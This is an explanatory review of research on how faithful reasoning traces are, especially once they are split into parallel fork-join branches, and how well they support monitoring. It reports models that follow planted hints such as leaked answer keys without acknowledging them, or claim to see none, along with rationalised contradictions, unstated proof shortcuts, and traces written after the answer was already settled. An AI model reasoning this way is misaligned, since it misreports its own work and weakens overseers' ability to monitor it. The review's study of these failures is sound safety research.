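# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought traces restructured for parallel execution

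## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and parallel execution

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Traces help models solve harder problems, and they give people something to read when they want to know how a model arrived at an answer. They also take a long time to produce, because the model writes them strictly in order. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups therefore began converting finished traces into a form whose parts can run at the same time. A second language model cuts the trace into steps, sorts the steps into branches and rewrites the text, and the researchers then train a model on the result. After this conversion, the trace may no longer describe the reasoning that took place.

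### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is then a product of conditional probabilities, as Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse*, set it out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

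The bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so the model cannot choose the hundredth token until the ninety-ninth exists. The model uses earlier tokens through attention, which scores each visible token for its relevance to the current position and mixes in information from each according to its score. A mask hides whatever comes later in the text. Some parallel systems change the mask so that it also hides one part of the earlier text from another.

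Extra hardware does little to shorten the wait for a sequential reasoning trace. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions single tasks that take tens of hours, and *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest traces at hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens. Diffusion language models are a partial exception because they refine many tokens of a block together, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes that one such model still reasons sequentially from one block to the next.

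The written steps are part of the model's computation. Within a single pass, information in a Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all leading models) moves only upward through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. This is the best general reason to expect traces to carry real information about a computation, but it doesn't guarantee that they do, because other relevant reasoning may stay inside the layers and the model may use tokens in ways that don't match their meaning to a reader.

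Two kinds of training shape what a model writes. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make each next token in a set of example texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Korbak and colleagues observe that when the score depends only on the final answer, training influences the trace only through its usefulness in reaching a correct answer.

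### Faithfulness and three properties that resemble it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace correctly reports the computation that produced the answer. The usual starting point is the definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), under which an explanation of any kind is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Explanations are approximations that lose information, so it is always possible to find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. Every method would therefore fail a yes-or-no test, and the results wouldn't show which methods are good enough to use.

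A reasoning trace can be correct without being faithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. Researchers found that one pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is valid but doesn't match the computation the researchers found. Claude gave this explanation on request after answering, so the case illustrates the distinction but doesn't measure how often traces are unfaithful. Broader evidence also suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, scored traces for unfaithfulness on mathematical and multi-step factual questions and found only weak or inconsistent links with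 whether the answers were right.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judges can measure an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it seems to people, but not its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for restructured traces because an annotator model, which splits and rewrites the original trace, can easily make it tidier and more persuasive without making it more faithful to the underlying computation.

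Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness, and Korbak and colleagues argue that an incomplete trace can still be a valuable safety layer. A trace might omit most of a computation and still contain a sentence that reveals a bad plan.

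*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one study with some evidence of faithfulness but poor monitoring, and another with accurate monitoring but no evidence of faithfulness. In the first, altering an internal signal associated with a step that appeared in the model's security analyses changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is some evidence that the stated step mattered. But a jury of language models, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, below the 0.53 from always giving the most common grade. In the second study, a monitor identified all 22 cases correctly when asked whether a false appeal to an expert had swayed an answer. A rule that looked only at the final answers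 did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show that the traces were faithful.

### The fork-join format

Most of the parallel systems use a layout that programmers call fork and join. The model first writes a short outline of what each branch will do. It then writes the branches, which are stretches of reasoning marked as able to run at the same time. At the join, the branches end and the model continues in a single text with access to all their results.

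Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a competition problem: how many fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, have a numerator and denominator whose product is 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20)? Part of the original trace, which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote, works out how many times each prime divides 20!. Ten of the numbers up to 20 are multiples of 2, five of those are multiples of 4 and supply a second factor of 2, and so on. With ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, the sequential text runs in substance like this:

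```
Prime 2:   ⌊20/2⌋ + ⌊20/4⌋ + ⌊20/8⌋ + ⌊20/16⌋ = 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18
Prime 3:   ⌊20/3⌋ + ⌊20/9⌋ + ⌊20/27⌋ = 6 + 2 + 0 = 8
Prime 5:   ⌊20/5⌋ + ⌊20/25⌋ = 4 + 0 = 4
Prime 7:   ⌊20/7⌋ + ⌊20/49⌋ = 2 + 0 = 2
Prime 11:  ⌊20/11⌋ = 1, and likewise 13, 17 and 19
```

No line needs the result of the line above it. After conversion the same passage has this shape:

```
OUTLINE    Goal: the exponents of the primes in 20!
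           1. Prime 2     2. Prime 3     ...
BRANCH 1   ⌊20/2⌋ + ⌊20/4⌋ + ⌊20/8⌋ + ⌊20/16⌋ = 18
BRANCH 2   ⌊20/3⌋ + ⌊20/9⌋ + ⌊20/27⌋ = 8
...
JOIN       The exponents of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are 18, 8, 4, 2 and 1.
```

Generation now takes as long as the outline, the longest branch (here the one for 2) and the join combined, rather than as long as all the lines together. Gains in practice have been modest because much of a typical trace still runs in sequence. Yang and colleagues' Multiverse-32B produced between 1.15 and 1.18 tokens per sequential step on four benchmarks. Lian and colleagues report speedups of 1.14 to 1.53 times, and Zhang and colleagues report an average of about 1.7 times.

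A model can generate text in this format in two ways. In parallel mode, it writes each branch in a separate request that includes the question, everything before the fork and the outline, but no other branch. In sequential mode, it writes the whole text from left to right with all the earlier text available. A reader may be unable to tell from the finished text which mode was used.

The example is easy because every branch is clearly necessary and separate. Zhang and colleagues call such branches subtasks and distinguish them from trials, which are competing attempts at something uncertain. A claim that trials are independent needs more support, because a later attempt in an ordinary trace may well build on the failure of an earlier one. Trials are also common, making up 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel in DeepSeek-V4 traces on a set of very hard questions. Yang and colleagues,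 using different problems and their own categories, had found that about four in five branches were of the kind where every branch contributes.

### Four questions about one trace

Three models can have a hand in a restructured trace. For the 20! problem the source model, which did the original reasoning, was DeepSeek-R1; the annotator model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; and the fine-tuned model, which learned from the converted text, was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. To ask simply whether "the trace" is faithful is therefore ambiguous, and the ambiguity covers four questions:

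- Did the source trace faithfully report the source model's computation?
- Does the restructured trace preserve the source trace?
- Do its claims of independence match what the source model relied on?
- Do the fine-tuned model's own traces describe that model's own computation?

Even in the source trace, the written steps may not show how DeepSeek-R1 reached its results. Well before the sums above, it had written in passing that 20! contains 2¹⁸, 3⁸ and 5⁴. In the later line for prime 2, it may have produced the number 18 by adding 10, 5, 2 and 1. It may instead have recalled the factorisation from its training data, or copied the 18 from its own earlier sentence, and written a sum to fit. Checking the arithmetic cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experimenter could change the earlier 2¹⁸ to 2¹⁷ and see whether the sum still came to 18.

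The converted passage preserves the calculations in DeepSeek-R1's original trace but changes their place in the reasoning. In the original, the model first mentioned three of the exponents in the prime factorization of 20!, then counted eight primes. It reasoned that each prime power must go whole into the numerator or the denominator, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ordered pairs. It then considered whether the two numbers could be equal, and only at that point calculated the exponents, to show that 20! is not a perfect square. This check was unnecessary, because two equal numbers with no common factor are both 1. Half of 256 gives the answer, 128. The converted passage instead opens with a plan to find the exponents, carries it out branch by branch and collects the results. The mathematics is sound, but a reader who took the passage as a record would conclude that the model had set out to find the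 exponents and learned them when the branches were joined.

The join also lists five primes, while the source trace had eight. The published figure abbreviates text elsewhere, so the list may have been shortened only to save space. In a training example the omission would be serious, because five primes would lead to an answer of 16.

A fork-join text is meant to direct a computation rather than to record how a model reasoned. Lian and colleagues say openly that their converted traces reflect "post-hoc decomposition rather than the model's natural generative patterns". Faithfulness matters more once anyone reads such a text to learn how a model reasoned. Li and colleagues caution that processed traces can lose hedging and backtracking and gain a coherence the original lacked. They were discussing the summaries that companies publish in place of raw traces, and did not test the effect, but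 restructuring is the same kind of processing. Accuracy after training does not show whether a conversion preserved its source. Multiverse-32B scored 53.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 52.9% for a comparable model trained on the unconverted traces. Yang and colleagues take such results to show that conversion kept the quality of the data, which is reasonable if quality means usefulness for training.

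Independence can mean two things, and the 20! passage separates them. The exponent of 3 has no semantic dependence on the exponent of 2: judged from the text, it follows without it. Predictive dependence concerns the model's behaviour, and exists when the probability of writing a step changes once an earlier step is gone from the context. Liu and colleagues express the gap between the two with conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells about another when certain facts are already known. For a step A, let H be all the earlier steps and S a smallest set of them from which A follows, given the question q. The dependence that the visible logic leaves unexplained is

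I(A ; H∖S | q, S)

where H∖S means the earlier steps outside S. The quantity is zero when those other steps give no further help in predicting A. For the line on prime 3, S is empty, so any influence from the line on prime 2 counts as unexplained. Some influence is likely, if only because DeepSeek-R1 had just written one sum in that layout and was about to write another. Copying a layout is harmless. Copying a doubt, or a choice of method, would mean that the branches were less separate in the source model's reasoning than the converted text implies. An annotator model that judges only whether one step logically needs another will not catch either.

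Training then introduces a new computation, that of the fine-tuned model. If this model is given the same problem, it might write a branch for each prime. In parallel mode, the branch for 3 cannot read the branch for 2, so the branches are separate while they run, whether or not the corresponding steps were separate in DeepSeek-R1. In sequential mode, the format still presents the branches as separate, but nothing enforces this. In either mode, the model may have memorised the factorisation of 20! and write the sums without using them, or it may need them. Even a perfect conversion of a perfectly faithful source trace would not settle which, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the words of its examples without specifying how it computes them.

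## How faithful the original traces are

A restructured trace can preserve every line of the original and still be unfaithful if the original inaccurately describes how the source model reached its answer. Researchers test for this indirectly. Some add something to the question that influences the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Others alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. Several of these studies test DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the original 20! trace, and its scores depend heavily on the test.

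### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The feature changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. According to *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, the experiment compares similar cases whose traces all leave the feature out, which roughly holds the trace constant while the answer changes. On this reading, the trace can't be the only route from the question to the answer.

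Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which reasoning models followed a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none.

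Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. For each model and question, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question without a hint, and record the answer and the trace.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one particular wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

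The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of the 12 models answered every question once without a hint and six times with one, producing 41,832 responses in total. Young excluded one kind of hint because it only reordered the options, so there was no hint text for a trace to mention. In the remaining responses, models followed a hint in 10,276 cases.

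Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, later updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement may all have contributed to the difference.

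The acknowledgment rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposedly leaked answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Young guesses that safety training makes models more likely to discuss rule-breaking openly, while nothing comparable leads them to disclose deferring to someone.

A hint test checks only one of many influences, so whether a trace mentions the hint doesn't show whether it describes everything else correctly. Step 3 also has a weakness, because it relies on a single plain run to show what the model would have answered without the hint. Young set the models to give repeatable output, but the service that ran them could not guarantee it, so a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

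The test also depends on models following the hints. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all. Judging by its title, the post still considers such tests mostly useful. But when a model rarely follows hints, there are few cases to score, and the score is then weak evidence of how faithful its traces are on ordinary questions.

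### What counts as an acknowledgement

The choice of judge can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first used 38 text patterns to detect explicit references to the hint and found them in 74.4% of the traces. The second also passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace afresh on whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, which gave the 69.7% above.

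The gap between the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 depended on the hint. These are the shares of traces that each scored as acknowledging it:

| What the hint claimed | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
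| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the expert hint, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected two that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two applied different standards. A trace may note that a professor favours option B and then argue for B on other grounds. The pipeline's text patterns count the mention, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether the stated argument depends on it.

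DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 94.8% of the time when the pipeline judged its traces, and 74.8% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet. Young doesn't claim that either judge is correct, and had no human labels to check them against. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly a thousand tokens, although the median trace from one model, OLMo-3-7B, was 3,818 tokens long. If the text patterns missed an acknowledgement after that point, the panel would have missed it too.

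Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any readable account of a distributed computation has to leave things out. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the standard hint test marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Replacing each of those traces with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The traces that failed the hint test were evidently still contributing to the answer.

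Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates influence that runs through an intermediate step from influence that bypasses it. They found that hints the traces never mentioned still acted partly through the traces. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write down facts that favour the professor's option, and those facts might then determine the answer. This weakens the inference from Turpin and colleagues' experiment that a hint the trace doesn't mention must bypass it. Even so, a reader of such a trace would see the facts but not why the model picked them.

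Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a batch of k would mention the hint. If n of the sampled traces followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 for batches of 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and hints given through metadata or visual marks barely benefited from larger batches. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for gemma-3-4b as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, because 1 − 0.866¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. An annotator model works from a single trace, so the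 figure that matters for restructuring is the one for k = 1.

### Thinking text and final answers

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then a separate answer for the user, and hints show up far more often in the thinking text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking text in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The thinking-only share was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word.

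The data don't establish that models are holding something back, although the paper's title suggests it. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it involves the hint. The word lists are also crude. They include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long discussion of an exam question without referring to the hint, and they could miss a paraphrase. The difference between the thinking text and the answers is still too large to ignore, and it favours restructuring pipelines that work from the thinking text, since they start with the fuller record.

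### Editing the trace

Unlike hint tests, which detect causes missing from a trace, intervention tests measure whether the trace's text affects the answer at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In their truncation test, the researchers cut a trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer straight away. If it already gave its eventual answer, the remaining sentences had not been needed to reach it. In another test, a second model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When 24% was changed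 to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. In this case, the written step clearly affected the result.

How much the trace mattered varied widely between tasks. It changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Bigger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. A likely explanation is that a more capable model can answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.

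Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the trace helped for reasons other than its visible content. Replacing it with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content, did not improve accuracy. Having another model paraphrase the opening of the trace left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all tasks, so the exact phrasing probably did not carry hidden information. This is mildly encouraging for restructuring, because annotator models reword traces too. But those traces averaged four sentences, and the test measured accuracy, which a paraphrase can preserve even if it poorly describes how the model would have reached the answer.

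When researchers show a model a damaged trace and ask for the answer in a new turn, the model can solve the question from scratch. To prevent this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, damaged one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from that point in the same text. They used only traces in which the model had reached the correct answer in at least three steps. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, 7,691 such traces yielded 21,238 continuations.

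On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which Gemma was 86.5% accurate, the damaged step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations. The rate was 22.3% on MMLU, where accuracy was 74.8%, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks where accuracy was 57.9%. The answer therefore depended most on the written steps in the tasks where Gemma was least accurate. Jia and Mu had altered numbers only on GSM8K, so they ran further comparisons to separate the effect of the kind of damage from the effect of task difficulty. Altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

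They attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty and under 1% to the kind of damage. This split may not hold within every task. In their own results, misleading text produced an error rate of at most 24.2% on the same sort of arithmetic, far below the rate for altered numbers.

A correct answer after damage is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because the model may have ignored the false step or noticed and repaired it. Jia and Mu reclassified the recovered cases under four sets of instructions to the judge, and the share counted as silently ignoring the damage ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The judgment of whether the error had spread is much more reliable, since two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 sampled cases.

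The ambiguity is a particular problem for reasoning models. Planted errors spread much less often in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which often seemed to correct them in its trace. A model that corrects a planted error may be using its trace more carefully than a model that follows the error, but a test that counts only changed answers would rate the first model's trace as less important.

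Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. A text can influence an answer without describing how the model produced it. Whole-trace tests are also too coarse to show that two particular steps are independent, which requires a separate experiment on those steps.

### Rationalisation without a planted hint

All of these tests alter either the prompt or the trace, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no comparisons in which one question reverses the other, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so a model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

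Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its standard between two questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those traces, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each trace seems sensible on its own, so a reader can notice the change only by comparing them.

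Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 leading models each question ten times. They counted a question pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their data is still ambiguous, so differences between the lowest rates mean little.

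These rates can't be compared with the hint-test figures, because a hint-test rate covers only cases in which a known influence has worked, while this study divides by all the pairs. A contradiction also doesn't prove rationalisation, since rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in a median of 18% of the flagged pairs, the model kept the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Most of the other flagged pairs involved altered facts, and their cause is less certain.

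Their second experiment is closer to the material that restructuring pipelines use. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and kept only the correct solutions. They then searched these for essential steps that were clearly illogical and that the model did not acknowledge as such. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2 and saw that it failed. It then correctly concluded that there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the trace.

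Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts from the same developers. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, a shortcut appeared 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall, so shortcuts tend to recur on particular problems. An annotator model that accepted the Putnam trace's claim of "careful examination" could turn it into a labelled step or an outline entry, and the restructured text would then present work that the source model never wrote down.

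### Writing on after the answer is settled

A model may also reach its answer early and keep writing as if it were still deciding. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using three methods to try to predict each model's final answer from successive portions of its trace. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, estimated the probability of each option. Forced answering stopped the trace and made the model choose an option. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the trace had indicated one.

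On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. A gap near zero means the answer became readable inside the model at about the same pace as in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but did not disappear.

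In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed. An annotator model could plausibly split such a passage into one branch per option. The result would look like a parallel search, even though the probe could predict the answer from the model's activations from the start.

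This evidence has limits too. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a monitor has nothing to read at the first token. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had finished deciding or that later text couldn't have changed the outcome. In a question about Python, the probe first assigned the highest probability to a wrong option, and that probability rose. The estimate then changed as the trace described a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. It is also sensible to use a trace to check an answer that is probably right, even if the check usually changes nothing.

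Boppana and colleagues also argue that moments of visible doubt, such as backtracking, are mostly genuine. They write in their abstract that these moments occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe shows large shifts, but the contrast is weaker in their counts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, with 0.045 such moments per step in the less confident traces and 0.020 in the confident ones. They found no consistent pattern in whether the written doubt came before or after the internal shift. Backtracking therefore carries some information about uncertainty, which a pipeline may lose if it removes the backtracking, but it is an unreliable guide to when the shift happened.

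*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds the point where the answer settles by cutting a trace after each step and sampling an answer. This takes up to n + 1 runs for a trace of n steps, so the paper also trains probes to detect the point with less compute, including on math problems from MATH-500. A restructuring pipeline could use such a probe to mark the steps that came after the answer settled. This would keep readers from mistaking those steps for the ones that produced the answer, though it would not show that the marked steps were false.

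### Informative without being complete

These results have led to two quite different conclusions about what traces are good for. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating them as explanations, which it says is widespread. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that built chain-of-thought reasoning into a model or dataset, 244 also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did.

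METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, accepts the evidence of unfaithfulness but disputes that traces are useless. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR asks whether a trace contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, a lower bar than reporting everything that influenced a decision. It treats the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

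This helps to explain why the hint tests look so much worse. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything about it, because that takes no working out, whereas decoding a complicated clue takes several dependent steps, some of which the model has to write out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between traces that rationalise an answer and traces that carry out the computation, and argue that monitorability is what matters when people oversee a model. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think in writing from its tendency to do so, and note that the usual faithfulness tests don't separate the two. A change in training could remove the tendency. The need is more robust, but it shrinks as models learn to do more of their reasoning internally, so METR's result for the models of 2025 may not hold for stronger ones.

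For restructuring, this argument gives the most support to traces from problems that the source model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. The results on problem difficulty from Lanham, from Jia and Mu, and from Boppana and their colleagues agree with this, although those studies used different models and measured different things. Which problems are hard also depends on the model. The Putnam shortcuts show that a trace as a whole can matter to the answer even when one of its steps is presented as more fully worked out than the trace shows. Passing an overall test therefore doesn't justify having an annotator model treat each sentence as a true report.

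Li and colleagues object to treating evidence of monitorability as evidence of faithfulness, or vice versa. They separate four properties: whether anyone can see the trace, whether it reflects the computation, whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behaviour, and whether researchers can trace that behaviour to a compact mechanism inside the model. Even a well-informed monitor can fail. In their security study, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Such scores depend on the monitor's competence as well as the trace's contents, so they can't show that a trace was unfaithful.

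Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight should name the property it concerns and the exact text examined, and should mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, a developer who restructures DeepSeek-R1's traces can cite the studies above as partial evidence about the raw thinking text. The developer can't assume that a monitor that worked on that text will also work on the restructured version, because restructuring may remove what the monitor relied on. The monitor would have to be tested again on the text that people will read.

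## Splitting a trace into steps and deciding which are independent

To restructure a trace, an annotator model must cut it into steps and decide which steps need the results of others. It has only the text, but it can read all of it, including how each attempt turned out. The source model chose each step without knowing how it would turn out. SPRINT, Multiverse and ThreadWeaver, three systems for training models to reason in parallel, give their annotators different instructions, which affect how far a restructured trace can drift from the original.

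### Cutting the trace into steps

*Sprint* (Biju, Talaei et al., 2025) starts from 6,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The pipeline numbers every line and has OpenAI's GPT-4o return line numbers instead of copying the text, which reduces the cost and prevents GPT-4o from changing the wording while it looks for steps. A step is a logical part of the solution, such as trying a second method, and may contain many calculations. GPT-4o divides each step into a plan, where DeepSeek-R1 works out what to do, and an execution, where DeepSeek-R1 does the work. Any remark on the result goes into a separate comment. If the execution is shorter than three lines, the pipeline folds it into the plan and the step becomes "plan-only".

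In Multiverse, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a summary tree with at most two levels. Gemini lists the main steps of the trace, then breaks a main step into substeps if it contains several distinct thoughts. It must keep failed attempts and corrections, and make each case of a case analysis its own step. The tree only describes the steps, and Gemini later copies the original wording into the finished structure.

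ThreadWeaver uses a similar two-level list, but Lian and colleagues require GPT-5 to give each step a continuous range of numbered lines, starting on the line after the previous range ends. A simple program could therefore detect a skipped line, whereas finding an omission in Multiverse's tree requires comparing its summaries with the trace.

Step boundaries also limit which dependencies can be found later. If an annotator treats finding all the prime exponents of 20! as one step, nothing inside that step can run in parallel. Making each prime its own step allows the exponents to be computed in parallel branches, but it also creates many more pairs of steps to check for dependence.

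### Deciding what depends on what

In SPRINT, Biju and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the one that extracted the steps, to list each step's "parents", the earlier steps that must come immediately before it. The steps and their links form a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same step. The prompt describes the task as a scheduling problem. The model must find the arrangement that will "maximize speed" and leave out of a step's parents anything that could run at the same time as that step. The prompt does rule out parallel steps that depend on each other, but the goal of maximizing speed favors omitting a link when the model is unsure about it.

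Multiverse's instructions are stricter on this point. Gemini draws an arrow from step A to step B if B uses A's output, and steps can share a parallel group only if no arrow connects them. For substeps, using A's "insight" also counts as a dependency. Gemini then rewrites the tree with the parallel groups marked and a short reason for each. Both Multiverse and ThreadWeaver make an exception for conditional logic, where the annotator treats the "if" and "else" branches as independent. This is sensible for cases such as even and odd numbers, but riskier when the source model took up the second case only because of something it found in the first.

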